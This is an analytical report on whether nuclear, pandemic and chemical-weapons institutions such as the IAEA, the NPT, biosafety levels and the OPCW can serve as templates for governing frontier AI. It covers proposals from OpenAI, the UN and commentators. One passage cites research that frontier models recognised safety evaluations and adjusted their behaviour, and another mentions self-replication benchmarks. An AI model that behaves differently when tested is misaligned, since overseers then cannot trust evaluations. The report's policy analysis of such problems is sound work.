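# Nuclear and Pandemic Models for Governing AI: Where They Fit and Where They Do Not

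## What are the nuclear and pandemic templates, and who proposes them for AI?

Since 2023, company heads, diplomats and government advisers have called for advanced artificial intelligence to be governed by institutions modelled on those that states built for nuclear weapons and infectious disease. Some want an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Some point to the rules that laboratories follow when they handle dangerous germs. Others want the US government to race for the technology as it raced for the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. This report calls each of these a template, meaning an existing institution or programme that people copy, wholly or in part, when designing a new one. The templates can have conflicting aims. States set up the IAEA partly to keep nuclear technology out of more weapons programmes, while the Manhattan Project aimed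 to develop the bomb first, so a person may support using one as a template for AI and oppose using the other.

### The nuclear institutions

In 1942 the US government, fearing that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, put the Army in charge of a secret effort to build one, the Manhattan Project. The project cost about $2 billion and employed well over 100,000 people at its height, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two of its bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Most of the money went on the enormous plants needed to make fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The project's name has since become shorthand for any crash programme, meaning a concentrated, state-funded effort to build a technology before a rival does.

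After the Second World War, Congress had to decide who could know how the bomb worked, since another state could save years of work by reading the results. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about weapon design or the production of fissile material counts as "restricted data" from the moment it exists, even if the person who thought of it has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, and Britain, France and China had tested theirs by 1964.

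Reactors were spreading too, and a reactor that makes electricity also makes plutonium. The IAEA was meant to let countries have nuclear power without giving them the material for a weapon. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and it opened in Vienna in 1957. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary by Afina and Lewis (2023) for the London policy institute Chatham House, explains that the agency's statute requires it to promote nuclear technology for peace, health and prosperity, and to try to ensure that nobody uses that technology for military ends.

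The agency's work promoting peaceful uses of nuclear technology gets less attention than it deserves. Rafael Grossi, its director general, described some of this work in April 2026 at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidates Series*. His examples were radiotherapy, drought-resistant crops, and the release of male insects sterilized by radiation to fight dengue.

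The IAEA's policing job is called safeguards, the accounting and inspections it uses to check that no state diverts nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors visit power plants and research reactors and compare a government's records of its material with what they find. They cannot force anyone to comply, but they report to a board of governors made up of member states, which can refer a state to the UN Security Council.

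Afina and Lewis rate the safeguards as extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the late 1980s, though they concede that the agency did not stop North Korea. In 2023 they also listed Iran, "thus far", among the countries where the agency had helped to prevent a bomb. Iran is now a much weaker example. By April 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran over its nuclear and missile capabilities, and Grossi said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the talks he had attended in February had failed to prevent the war.

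The inspectors get most of their reach from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which states began signing in 1968 and which took effect in 1970. It responded to the fear that every new nuclear power would give its neighbours a reason to become one. Five countries that had already tested a bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons for the time being, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other country that joined gave up the right to build or acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. In return, these countries got a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of help with it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

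### The health institutions

Epidemics pose a different problem, because usually nobody intends them. States founded the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1948 to coordinate health work that no country could do alone, and controlling infectious disease was among its top priorities. Getting governments to report outbreaks candidly has always been difficult. Early reporting helps other countries, but they may respond by closing their borders to the reporting country's goods and travellers.

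The International Health Regulations are binding WHO rules meant to stop disease from crossing borders while avoiding needless damage to trade and travel. Under the version that states adopted in 2005, a government must tell the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event on its territory may amount to an international health emergency. It must also maintain the laboratories and surveillance needed to detect such events. The WHO's director-general can declare an emergency and recommend measures, which governments are free to ignore. The WHO has no counterpart to the IAEA's inspectors and no general right to enter a country to investigate.

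Biosafety levels apply on a smaller scale, to individual laboratories that handle pathogens. The four levels are increasingly strict sets of containment rules, meant to reduce the risk that researchers will infect themselves or carry a germ outside. At level 1, a student can work on a harmless strain of bacteria at an open bench. At level 4, staff who handle viruses such as Ebola wear full-body suits with their own air supply or work through the gloves of a sealed cabinet. The level depends mainly on what scientists already know about the germ and on the work they plan to do with it.

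Some experiments are dangerous even in a good laboratory. In 2011 two research teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Their work set off a long argument over whether anyone should do such experiments or publish them. People feared an accident, and they also feared that someone would deliberately use the published method to cause harm. US officials later required extra review before publicly funding research likely to make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or kill more often.

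People who cite "the pandemic template" as a precedent for AI may therefore mean a duty on governments to report trouble after it starts, rules for containing a hazard inside one building, or a committee that decides whether an experiment should happen.

### A few terms from AI

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Developers produce the weights through training, in which they feed the model huge quantities of text, images and other data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs.

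Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI model, and training takes a great deal of it. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. The work mostly happens on specialised chips, many of them graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less hardware than training it.

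A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model at the frontier this year will probably be ordinary in a year or two. Some developers keep their models' weights on their own machines and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer has no practical way to get them back.

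### Who has asked for which template

The best-known request for a nuclear template came from OpenAI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief executive, president and chief scientist, published *Governance of superintelligence*, a short essay about AI systems far more capable than people. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build such systems. Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Projects below the threshold, including open-source ones, would be exempt.

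That same month, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and many leading researchers signed it. The statement proposed no institution, but it led people to associate AI with those two risks. The Elders, a group of former heads of state and senior officials, cited it when they argued that the permissive rules under which the internet grew up would be inadequate for AI.

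António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the idea within weeks, saying in June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA but that only member states could create one. By July he was also naming the UN's civil aviation agency and its climate science panel as possible models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has wanted governments to start with a scientific panel like the one on climate, then set up a joint research centre like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Eventually, something like the IAEA would monitor unsafe projects.

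In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a crash programme to reach artificial general intelligence, by which it meant systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The commission, which Congress created to study the security side of trade with China, listed this "Manhattan Project-like" programme first among its annual recommendations. It wanted Congress to give the government long-term contracting authority with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI projects the same priority for supplies as urgent defence projects. The commission was concerned that China might get there first, and it used the Manhattan Project to argue that the United States should win. Eighteen months earlier, Altman and his colleagues had used another part of nuclear history to argue for international supervision.

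Biosafety levels have drawn less attention as a template for AI, and their use began at a company. In September 2023 the AI developer Anthropic voluntarily adopted "AI Safety Levels" for its own models. These are loosely patterned on the laboratory levels and call for stricter precautions as a model's dangerous abilities grow.

Interest in both families of template rose sharply in September 2026, as world leaders prepared to meet at the UN General Assembly. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the international agency that inspects for chemical weapons, wrote *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* for TIME magazine (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026). The article cites nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as proof that the world has governed global risks before. In a statement for The Elders after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, Robinson had already rejected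 voluntary agreements between companies and a handful of countries and called for binding, globally agreed rules.

The day before the TIME article appeared, Ivonne A-Baki, who was running against IAEA head Grossi to succeed Guterres, called for the world to regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. A-Baki is an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat and former Ecuadorian trade minister whom Tonga had nominated. Her interview with the news agency AFP ran in Lithuanian as Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She said that the world was close to a third world war in which AI would be a threat alongside nuclear weapons, and that humanity's most pressing tasks were to give up nuclear weapons and regulate AI. She wanted the United States and China to reach an agreement on AI.

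That is more a comparison of dangers than a design. A-Baki named no agency, treaty model or inspection scheme. She accepted that paralysis in the Security Council was a problem, but would not commit to changing which five countries hold a veto. That paralysis matters to anyone who wants nuclear-style rules, because IAEA referrals go to the Security Council. Grossi has been vaguer still about AI. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he argued that international bodies do well when they have a clear mandate and provide a service that states cannot provide alone, as in civil aviation and telecommunications. He mentioned AI in passing, as a field where people were asking for another such body, and called it a bigger debate.

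### The United Nations after the Bridgetown summit

By the autumn of 2026 the UN had two AI bodies, neither of them an inspectorate. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces both partly to a 2024 report by an advisory board to Secretary-General Guterres. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gathers evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to talk. Governments first met for the Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, and GDN Online reported that a treaty was not the aim.

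At the General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). They agreed less on how to respond. Finland and Norway led 20 other countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the model-sharing company Hugging Face briefed the Security Council and asked for common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These events are described in the summary published with Aguirre (2026), *Statement*, a response from the head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre went further, demanding compulsory licensing and a halt to the most dangerous lines of development.

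On 23 November Barbados and the UN held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which drew more than 250 representatives of governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. Guterres asked member states there to develop, within a year, "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" with independent oversight, according to AFP's report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He suggested they start with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. He also said that no single model existed for countries to follow in dealing with AI's risks, according to 谭's (2026) Chinese-language report for Xinhua, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*.

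The summit's document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is largely about capacity. It urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of GPUs that several countries could share. This is much closer to the NPT's promise of help with peaceful technology than to its inspections. However, participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and Finland's minister linked the summit to the Finnish-Norwegian declaration, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

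A day later Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned the public's trust because "we acted to hold their makers to account" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). This treats nuclear energy as one well-regulated industry among several, a weaker use of the precedent than his 2023 proposal. It is uncertain whether anything will come of the deadline. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, and the UN had not chosen his successor when he spoke. AFP's reporter, in The Express Tribune, called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. In the United States, the companies had agreed in September to a voluntary code of conduct.

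### The worry about misfit

Critics worry that these borrowed arrangements depend on conditions that AI does not meet. Afina and Lewis point out that making a nuclear weapon requires special materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is general-purpose software, so IAEA-style inspectors might count the wrong thing or find nothing to count. Secrecy rules written to protect bomb designs in government laboratories could cut off the outside researchers who find faults in products that private companies already sell to the public. A crash programme assumes a rival, a definite goal and a state able to direct the work, and it could speed up a dangerous race if those assumptions are wrong. With all three, critics also fear lock-in, where an early choice becomes hard to reverse even after people can see that it was a poor one. An inspectorate acquires staff and a treaty, a secrecy law acquires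 officials who administer it, and a large programme acquires contractors.

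## Which differences between AI and nuclear technology matter for governance?

The critics' general case against nuclear models for AI is that the nuclear regime (the IAEA, the NPT and the export controls around them) works because of certain properties of nuclear technology, and that AI lacks them. If both premises are true, a copy of the regime for AI will fail, however well its designers draft the treaty.

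*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes this case most clearly. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, argue that AI has uses everywhere, while nuclear technology has a narrow range of important uses; that AI depends on nothing governments can reliably withhold, while nuclear technology needs an input that some states can deny to others; and that AI gives an advantage that comes in degrees, while a state either has the strategic value of a nuclear weapon or lacks it.

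For the conclusion to follow, the regime has to need these properties. It isn't enough that they helped.

### Narrow use

Horowitz and Kahn point out that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and that the bomb is still the most important use of nuclear technology in relations between states. AI has thousands of uses, most of them commercial. They accept that a model might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but so might a physics doctorate, and nobody regulates doctorates like weapons. That comparison is a little glib, because a doctorate takes years and trains one person, while a million people can get advice from a single model at once.

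Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that there are "hard lines" between peaceful and military nuclear work. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The United States builds on this in arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which get reactor fuel and agree not to enrich. Nobody can draw such a line through an AI model, because the system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

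Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, disputes that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military uses. She writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most proliferation crises centred on opposing views of where that line was. The physics of enrichment supports her view. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that fissions easily, most power reactors need 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs around 90%. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to any of these levels, and most of the work of reaching 90% is done by the time the uranium reaches 5%. Iran and its opponents argued for two decades about how much enrichment a peaceful programme could include. Governments bargained over such questions and sometimes failed to settle them.

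Röhrlich is right about the history, but her reply only partly supports the defenders' case. Governments that argued about enrichment could argue over a percentage that inspectors could measure. The obvious equivalent for AI is the amount of compute used in training, which indicates a model's scale but is a poor guide to what anyone will do with it. This lack of a good measure could matter a great deal, even if the lack of a natural line between good and bad uses matters little.

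Dwarkesh Patel also argues from AI's generality in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, a March 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He is responding to people who think AI is so similar to the nuclear bomb that the US government must be able to take control of the companies building it. Patel replies that a bomb does one thing, while AI is closer to industrialisation, and that the same logic would have let a nineteenth-century government requisition any factory it liked. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, he argues, and free societies banned and regulated those weapons but left industry as a whole alone. He wants the same approach for AI, with laws against specific destructive uses such as cyberattacks.

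That is a good argument against nationalising a whole industry. It is a weaker argument against nuclear-style controls, because Patel lists nuclear weapons among the products of industrialisation, and governments went well beyond banning their use by controlling nuclear material and monitoring the plants. A ban on use works reasonably well when the police can catch an offender before the damage becomes unbearable, but much less well if one person could kill thousands before anyone noticed.

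AI's generality is a strong argument against a nuclear-style regime for all AI, but a much weaker one against a regime for only a small part of it. OpenAI's 2023 proposal already exempted projects below a threshold. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its worst possible outcomes and industrialisation in its ordinary effects. He would leave most uses to standards, audits and liability law, and reserve measures such as capability thresholds and international coordination for the extreme uses.

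### An input that others can be denied

Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials". Its members sell to countries that want energy and refuse countries that want weapons. A cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere, and Horowitz and Kahn find no such thing in AI. Advanced chips come closest, though smuggling, Chinese competition and more efficient algorithms all weaken control over them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) is more hopeful about chips, because fewer firms make them than make most controlled nuclear goods.

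Even a perfect chip cartel could limit only who trains a frontier model, not who ends up with it. The nuclear cartel doesn't have this problem, because every bomb contains fissile material, so a state that wants more bombs needs more material. With AI, the expensive input goes into training, and copying the finished model costs almost nothing. Klyman and Piliero note that many models just one generation behind the best are free to download, and that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on their own data. Anyone with a copy would still need chips to run it on a large scale, so the cartel would keep some control, though it would be weaker.

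Belfield concedes that a trained model is intangible and bases his argument on the training run, which he compares to enriching uranium in centrifuges. Both need large, costly equipment that inspectors can find. He also says his proposals would be much less attractive if progress stopped depending on ever more compute. This is a reasonable defence of monitoring how models are trained, but such monitoring offers little help once the weights have leaked.

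The critics' account of the nuclear side is incomplete, because scarce material explains only part of why so few countries have the bomb. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, thought eight more countries might have it by 1973. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists them as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He also thought the cost might fall by a factor of two to five, after which many others could follow.

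Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany were all rich and technically able, but never built nuclear weapons. Japan now enriches uranium and owns tonnes of separated plutonium under IAEA safeguards, so it is not being denied the material for a weapon. Alliances, treaty pledges and domestic politics explain much of the four countries' restraint, and inspections helped to reassure their neighbours. Röhrlich notes that several people who shaped early nuclear policy believed they could not stop the weapons from spreading.

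An AI regime without a cartel could still have pledges and reassurance. But reassurance requires something inspectors can check, so the problem of measurement remains.

### A value that one has or lacks

Even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which came from long-standing fear of what Iran might acquire. They say AI doesn't work like this, and neither do aircraft carriers, machine guns or electricity. The advantage AI brings grows gradually as the AI improves.

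A nuclear non-proliferation regime exists to prevent a definite event, a country acquiring its first bomb. AI has no obvious equivalent. If freely available models are good enough for intelligence work, logistics and autonomous weapons, a state that cannot get the best model loses little by using one of them instead.

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated. The first warhead mattered most, but the superpowers would hardly have built tens of thousands if it were the only one that mattered.

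Horowitz and Kahn allow for one exception. A future superintelligence might give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage, in which case AI too would have an all-or-nothing value, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Patel similarly concedes that if only one entity could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might use its lead to take over the world, it should not be a private company. But he expects many competitors, so his disagreement with those who compare AI to the bomb is largely about whether one entity will gain such a lead.

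AI that improves itself could produce such a lead. Suppose two developers' capabilities both double every D months, and one developer trails the other by L months. The leader is then 2^(L/D) times as capable. If the doubling time is a year, a six-month lag makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable. If AI took over the research and cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would make the leader 64 times as capable.

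This is an illustration, not a forecast. There is no agreed scale for measuring when AI capability has doubled, the follower might steal the leader's weights, and chip shortages or slow experiments might hold both developers back. The illustration does show that a modest lead could become decisive without any sudden jump in the technology. Makrehchi suggests watching for evidence that AI systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without human oversight, which he would count as a sign of a real break with earlier technologies.

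If the break comes, one of the critics' three differences would disappear, but the nuclear template still would not fit. The prospect of a decisive advantage would give governments a stronger reason both to want controls and to cheat on them, and software would be no easier to count.

### Agreement about the danger

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, adds a political condition to the technical ones, arguing that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and agree on what it consists of. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown states the danger of nuclear weapons. Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and they worried that talk of one was drawing attention away from existing harms, especially to minorities and people in developing countries.

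The evidence has grown since then. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, cites findings by the UK's AI Security Institute that frontier models can do cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with more than ten years' experience. The models also succeeded in more than 60% of benchmark tests of self-replication, though the institute thought real-world replication unlikely under current conditions. These findings about capabilities fall short of a demonstrated catastrophe, and governments still disagree about how to respond.

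The nuclear regime did not begin with broad agreement. Röhrlich calls it too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop the bomb from spreading. They took more than a decade after the war to set up the first international nuclear authority, and they adopted the instruments states would accept, which were not always the most reliable. Belfield expects tests by government institutes to build agreement about AI in a similar way, by producing evidence on what each model could help someone do. A lack of consensus may well explain why no AI inspectorate exists, but it is not a reason to think one would fail if states came to want it.

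### What else the comparison is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works and found that many scholars who compare AI with nuclear technology are not trying to copy the nuclear regime. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports that linked AI with nuclear terms such as "arms control" or "IAEA". She chose among them by reading titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up their reference lists.

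She sorted the works into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Across these areas, she found that authors also draw on nuclear history for concepts, warnings and bolder options. AI doesn't have to closely resemble a nuclear weapon for nuclear history to be useful in these ways.

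Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the nuclear deterrence concept of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could attack its AI infrastructure. Eoin McNamara's *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) takes up a gentler Cold War idea, in which one side makes a small conciliatory move and invites the other to match it, and the two build from there.

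The best-known warning is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal for an international body to control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement the American lead. In a study that Hatz reviews, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage. They add that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If they are right, a race for a decisive lead in self-improving AI would be a bad time to negotiate a similar treaty.

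The same episode widens the range of options people will discuss. Because great powers once seriously considered giving up control of their most powerful technology, a proposal for international control of AI is harder to dismiss as unrealistic.

Hatz makes a good case that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even though the two differ. The comparison can provide warnings, and some of them depend on the differences, as when someone studies the IAEA's methods and finds that they wouldn't work on software. This doesn't weaken the case against copying nuclear governance, and Hatz herself counts the many criticisms of an "IAEA for AI" among the useful warnings.

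Her selection rules also limit what we can conclude from the number 43. She left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely enough with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations for AI. Those rules are sensible for a review of lessons, but they favour people who already thought nuclear history was worth studying. A wider range of options is also not always a gain, because a precedent can make bad ideas respectable as well as bold ones.

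### The IAEA's functions, one at a time

The IAEA does several jobs, though both sides tend to talk about the nuclear model as if it were one thing. Its statute, as published in the United Nations treaty collection, covers supplying materials and equipment, exchanging information, training scientists and applying safeguards. The copy at PNNL, a US national laboratory, also includes a duty to set safety standards. Emergency response grew after the 1986 Chornobyl accident, when states agreed conventions on early notification and on assistance. A 2020 IAEA fact sheet lists 127 parties to the first and 122 to the second.

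| IAEA function | Does it depend on a scarce physical input? | What an AI version would need |
|---|---|---|
| Material accounting | Yes | Something countable that tracks the danger |
| Safety standards | No | Tests that show when a system is safe enough |
| Technical help | Partly: supplying fuel and equipment does, training people does not | Help that countries cannot easily get elsewhere |
| Emergency response | No, though radiation helps outsiders to notice an accident | Prompt reports, and experts who can act on them |
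| Convening | No | Governments and companies willing to attend |

The critics have a strong case on material accounting. Rost explains that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas testers can show that an AI model has some ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. He rated the IAEA on six measures of good governance and attributed its strong score for accountability to physical verification. He also gave it a strong score for dividing authority between international and national bodies, which does not depend on physical verification. These are one analyst's ratings, but they suggest that the agency's strengths have more than one source.

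A function marked "no" in the table may still be hard to transfer. Safety standards need no scarce material, but they do need trustworthy tests, and Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised safety evaluations with close to 80% accuracy and adjusted their behaviour. Several critics prefer a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, but it would face this problem as much as one modelled on the IAEA.

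The NPT also offers technical help as part of its bargain over inspections. A similar offer for AI would give states less reason to accept inspections if good models were free to download. Belfield would instead offer access to advanced chips, so the incentive would again depend on a scarce input.

Nuclear emergency arrangements cover both notification and assistance, and assistance looks easier to adapt to AI. In 1986 monitors at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chornobyl before the Soviet government had admitted to the accident. A stolen or runaway model releases no fallout for others to detect, so an AI notification rule would depend more heavily on the candour of whoever had the accident. For assistance, the IAEA's *International assistance* describes a scheme in which states offer trained teams and equipment in advance. The agency assesses requests, coordinates the help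 and may send a fact-finding mission. An AI agency could keep a similar list of specialists without controlling any material.

The critics' argument therefore defeats some borrowings from nuclear governance but barely affects others, so the fit has to be judged separately for each function. Anyone setting up the inspectorate OpenAI proposed would need to decide what it should measure. For the help requested at Bridgetown, finding someone to pay is a harder problem than measurement.

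## Can treaties between states govern AI that private companies build?

Private companies build most frontier models, and companies do not sign treaties. The NPT was a bargain among governments about a technology that governments had largely developed themselves. Critics therefore think it would be a poor fit for AI even if inspectors found something useful to measure, because an AI treaty might bind governments that don't build the models.

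### How a treaty reaches a company

A treaty affects a company only when the company's government writes the treaty's obligations into domestic law and enforces them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, works this way. Members promise never to make, hold or use chemical weapons, and they must make it a crime for any person or company on their territory to do so. Each member also sets up a national office to deal with the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

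Much of that office's work is paperwork. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) quotes the main duty, under which every member "shall make annual declarations regarding the relevant chemicals and facilities". Governments can't complete these declarations from their own files alone. Britain's draw on information from companies, universities and public bodies, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Britain reports past activity within 90 days of the end of the year, and planned activity at least 60 days before the year begins, or 90 days for the most dangerous chemicals.

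OPCW inspectors can enter a private factory because the state has agreed to let them in, and state officials escort them. If a company refuses entry, the OPCW cannot fine it. The government has to secure access, with a warrant if necessary, or the government itself is in breach of the treaty.

A treaty on frontier models could work the same way, without any unusual legal mechanism. Congress and the Chinese government would each require their own country's developers to report large training runs and test results, and both countries would admit inspectors.

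### Why critics expect the chain to break

Critics raise practical doubts about using treaties to govern privately built AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, discuss a contrast that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison drew in 2023. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are driving AI, and companies competing with one another may give too little weight to national interests. AI also changes quickly, so a treaty may be out of date by the time diplomats finish it. Diplomats worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1980 to 1992, and it took almost five more years to come into force, which in total is far longer than any AI model stays at the frontier.

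A government that signs an AI treaty may not know what it is promising, because the company building a system learns what it can do first. When the superpowers negotiated over missiles, each knew its own missiles well. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, conclude that one private firm can now produce offensive cyber capability on a scale that states cannot match. If a government had promised in March that nobody on its territory would build such a system, it could have been in breach without knowing.

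Companies also work across borders in ways a chemical plant does not. A developer can train a model in one country, run it in a second and sell access in a third. Dodge and Hochberg cite reports that customers in China kept using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service after OpenAI nominally barred the region. They also describe a 2025 fraud case in Singapore, where prosecutors accused three men of misleading suppliers about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

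Most states have no frontier developer, so they have little to offer in a negotiation and would mainly be accepting rules that others wrote. Open-weight models are hard to regulate for a different reason. A government can license the company or university that releases a model, but the people who later modify the weights may be scattered volunteers with no compliance department and no site to inspect.

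### Inspecting commercial chemical plants

The chemical industry was private, international and full of dual-use products long before the Chemical Weapons Convention. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A ban on all dangerous chemicals would have shut down useful factories, so the convention defines a chemical weapon largely by its purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use and its type and quantity fit that use.

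Purpose is hard to inspect, so the negotiators added lists and tonnages. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some industrial use but can easily be turned into weapons, such as an ink ingredient that is also the basis of mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene. A catch-all category for plants that could switch to making weapons covers sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year of ordinary organic chemicals, or more than 30 tonnes of a single one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Explosives and pure hydrocarbons don't count. A plant manager can tell from the production records whether the site must report.

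The OPCW visits plants with the more dangerous chemicals according to risk. It chooses Schedule 3 and catch-all plants partly at random, giving weight to geographical spread and to what it knows about each site. Each year, a country has to accept no more than three of these visits plus 5% of the number of such sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites therefore has to accept at most eight. That limit makes sense for an industry with thousands of similar plants, but it would be a poor choice for frontier AI, where a handful of companies matter most and inspectors would want to see all of them.

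Trade secrets were a serious obstacle, so the negotiators gave the convention a separate annex on confidentiality, and inspectors are personally bound to secrecy. Lower-risk plants get five days' notice of a visit, which normally lasts no more than 24 hours. Inspectors can analyse samples with their instruments in a "blinded" mode, which shows whether a listed chemical is present and hides the rest. A similar test for AI would report one fact about a model without exposing its weights or how the company trained it.

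American chemical companies helped design these rules, hosted trial inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty in 1997. They had a commercial motive too, since the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined.

Industry inspections are fairly sparse. The OPCW used to plan 241 a year, but cut the number during the pandemic and set it at 200 for both 2024 and 2025. Over 80 of the convention's then 191 members had chemical plants subject to verification, according to an undated article in Diplomat Magazine. A document from UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, gives a much larger total of 3,518 inspections by the end of August 2025, but those concerned chemical weapons themselves, not private industry.

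The worst failures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have involved governments. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The convention has a good record of helping willing governments supervise their chemical companies, but it has done much less about governments unwilling to comply.

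### Private companies under nuclear safeguards

The IAEA also inspects private companies. Japan's commercial reactors belong to power companies, which keep accounts of their nuclear material. The Japanese government passes these accounts to the agency, and inspectors check them on site.

Commercial enrichment plants were harder to inspect, because a centrifuge design is valuable to competitors and to anyone who wants a bomb. In the early 1980s, the countries with centrifuge technology worked out a compromise with the IAEA. Inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times a year and along agreed routes.

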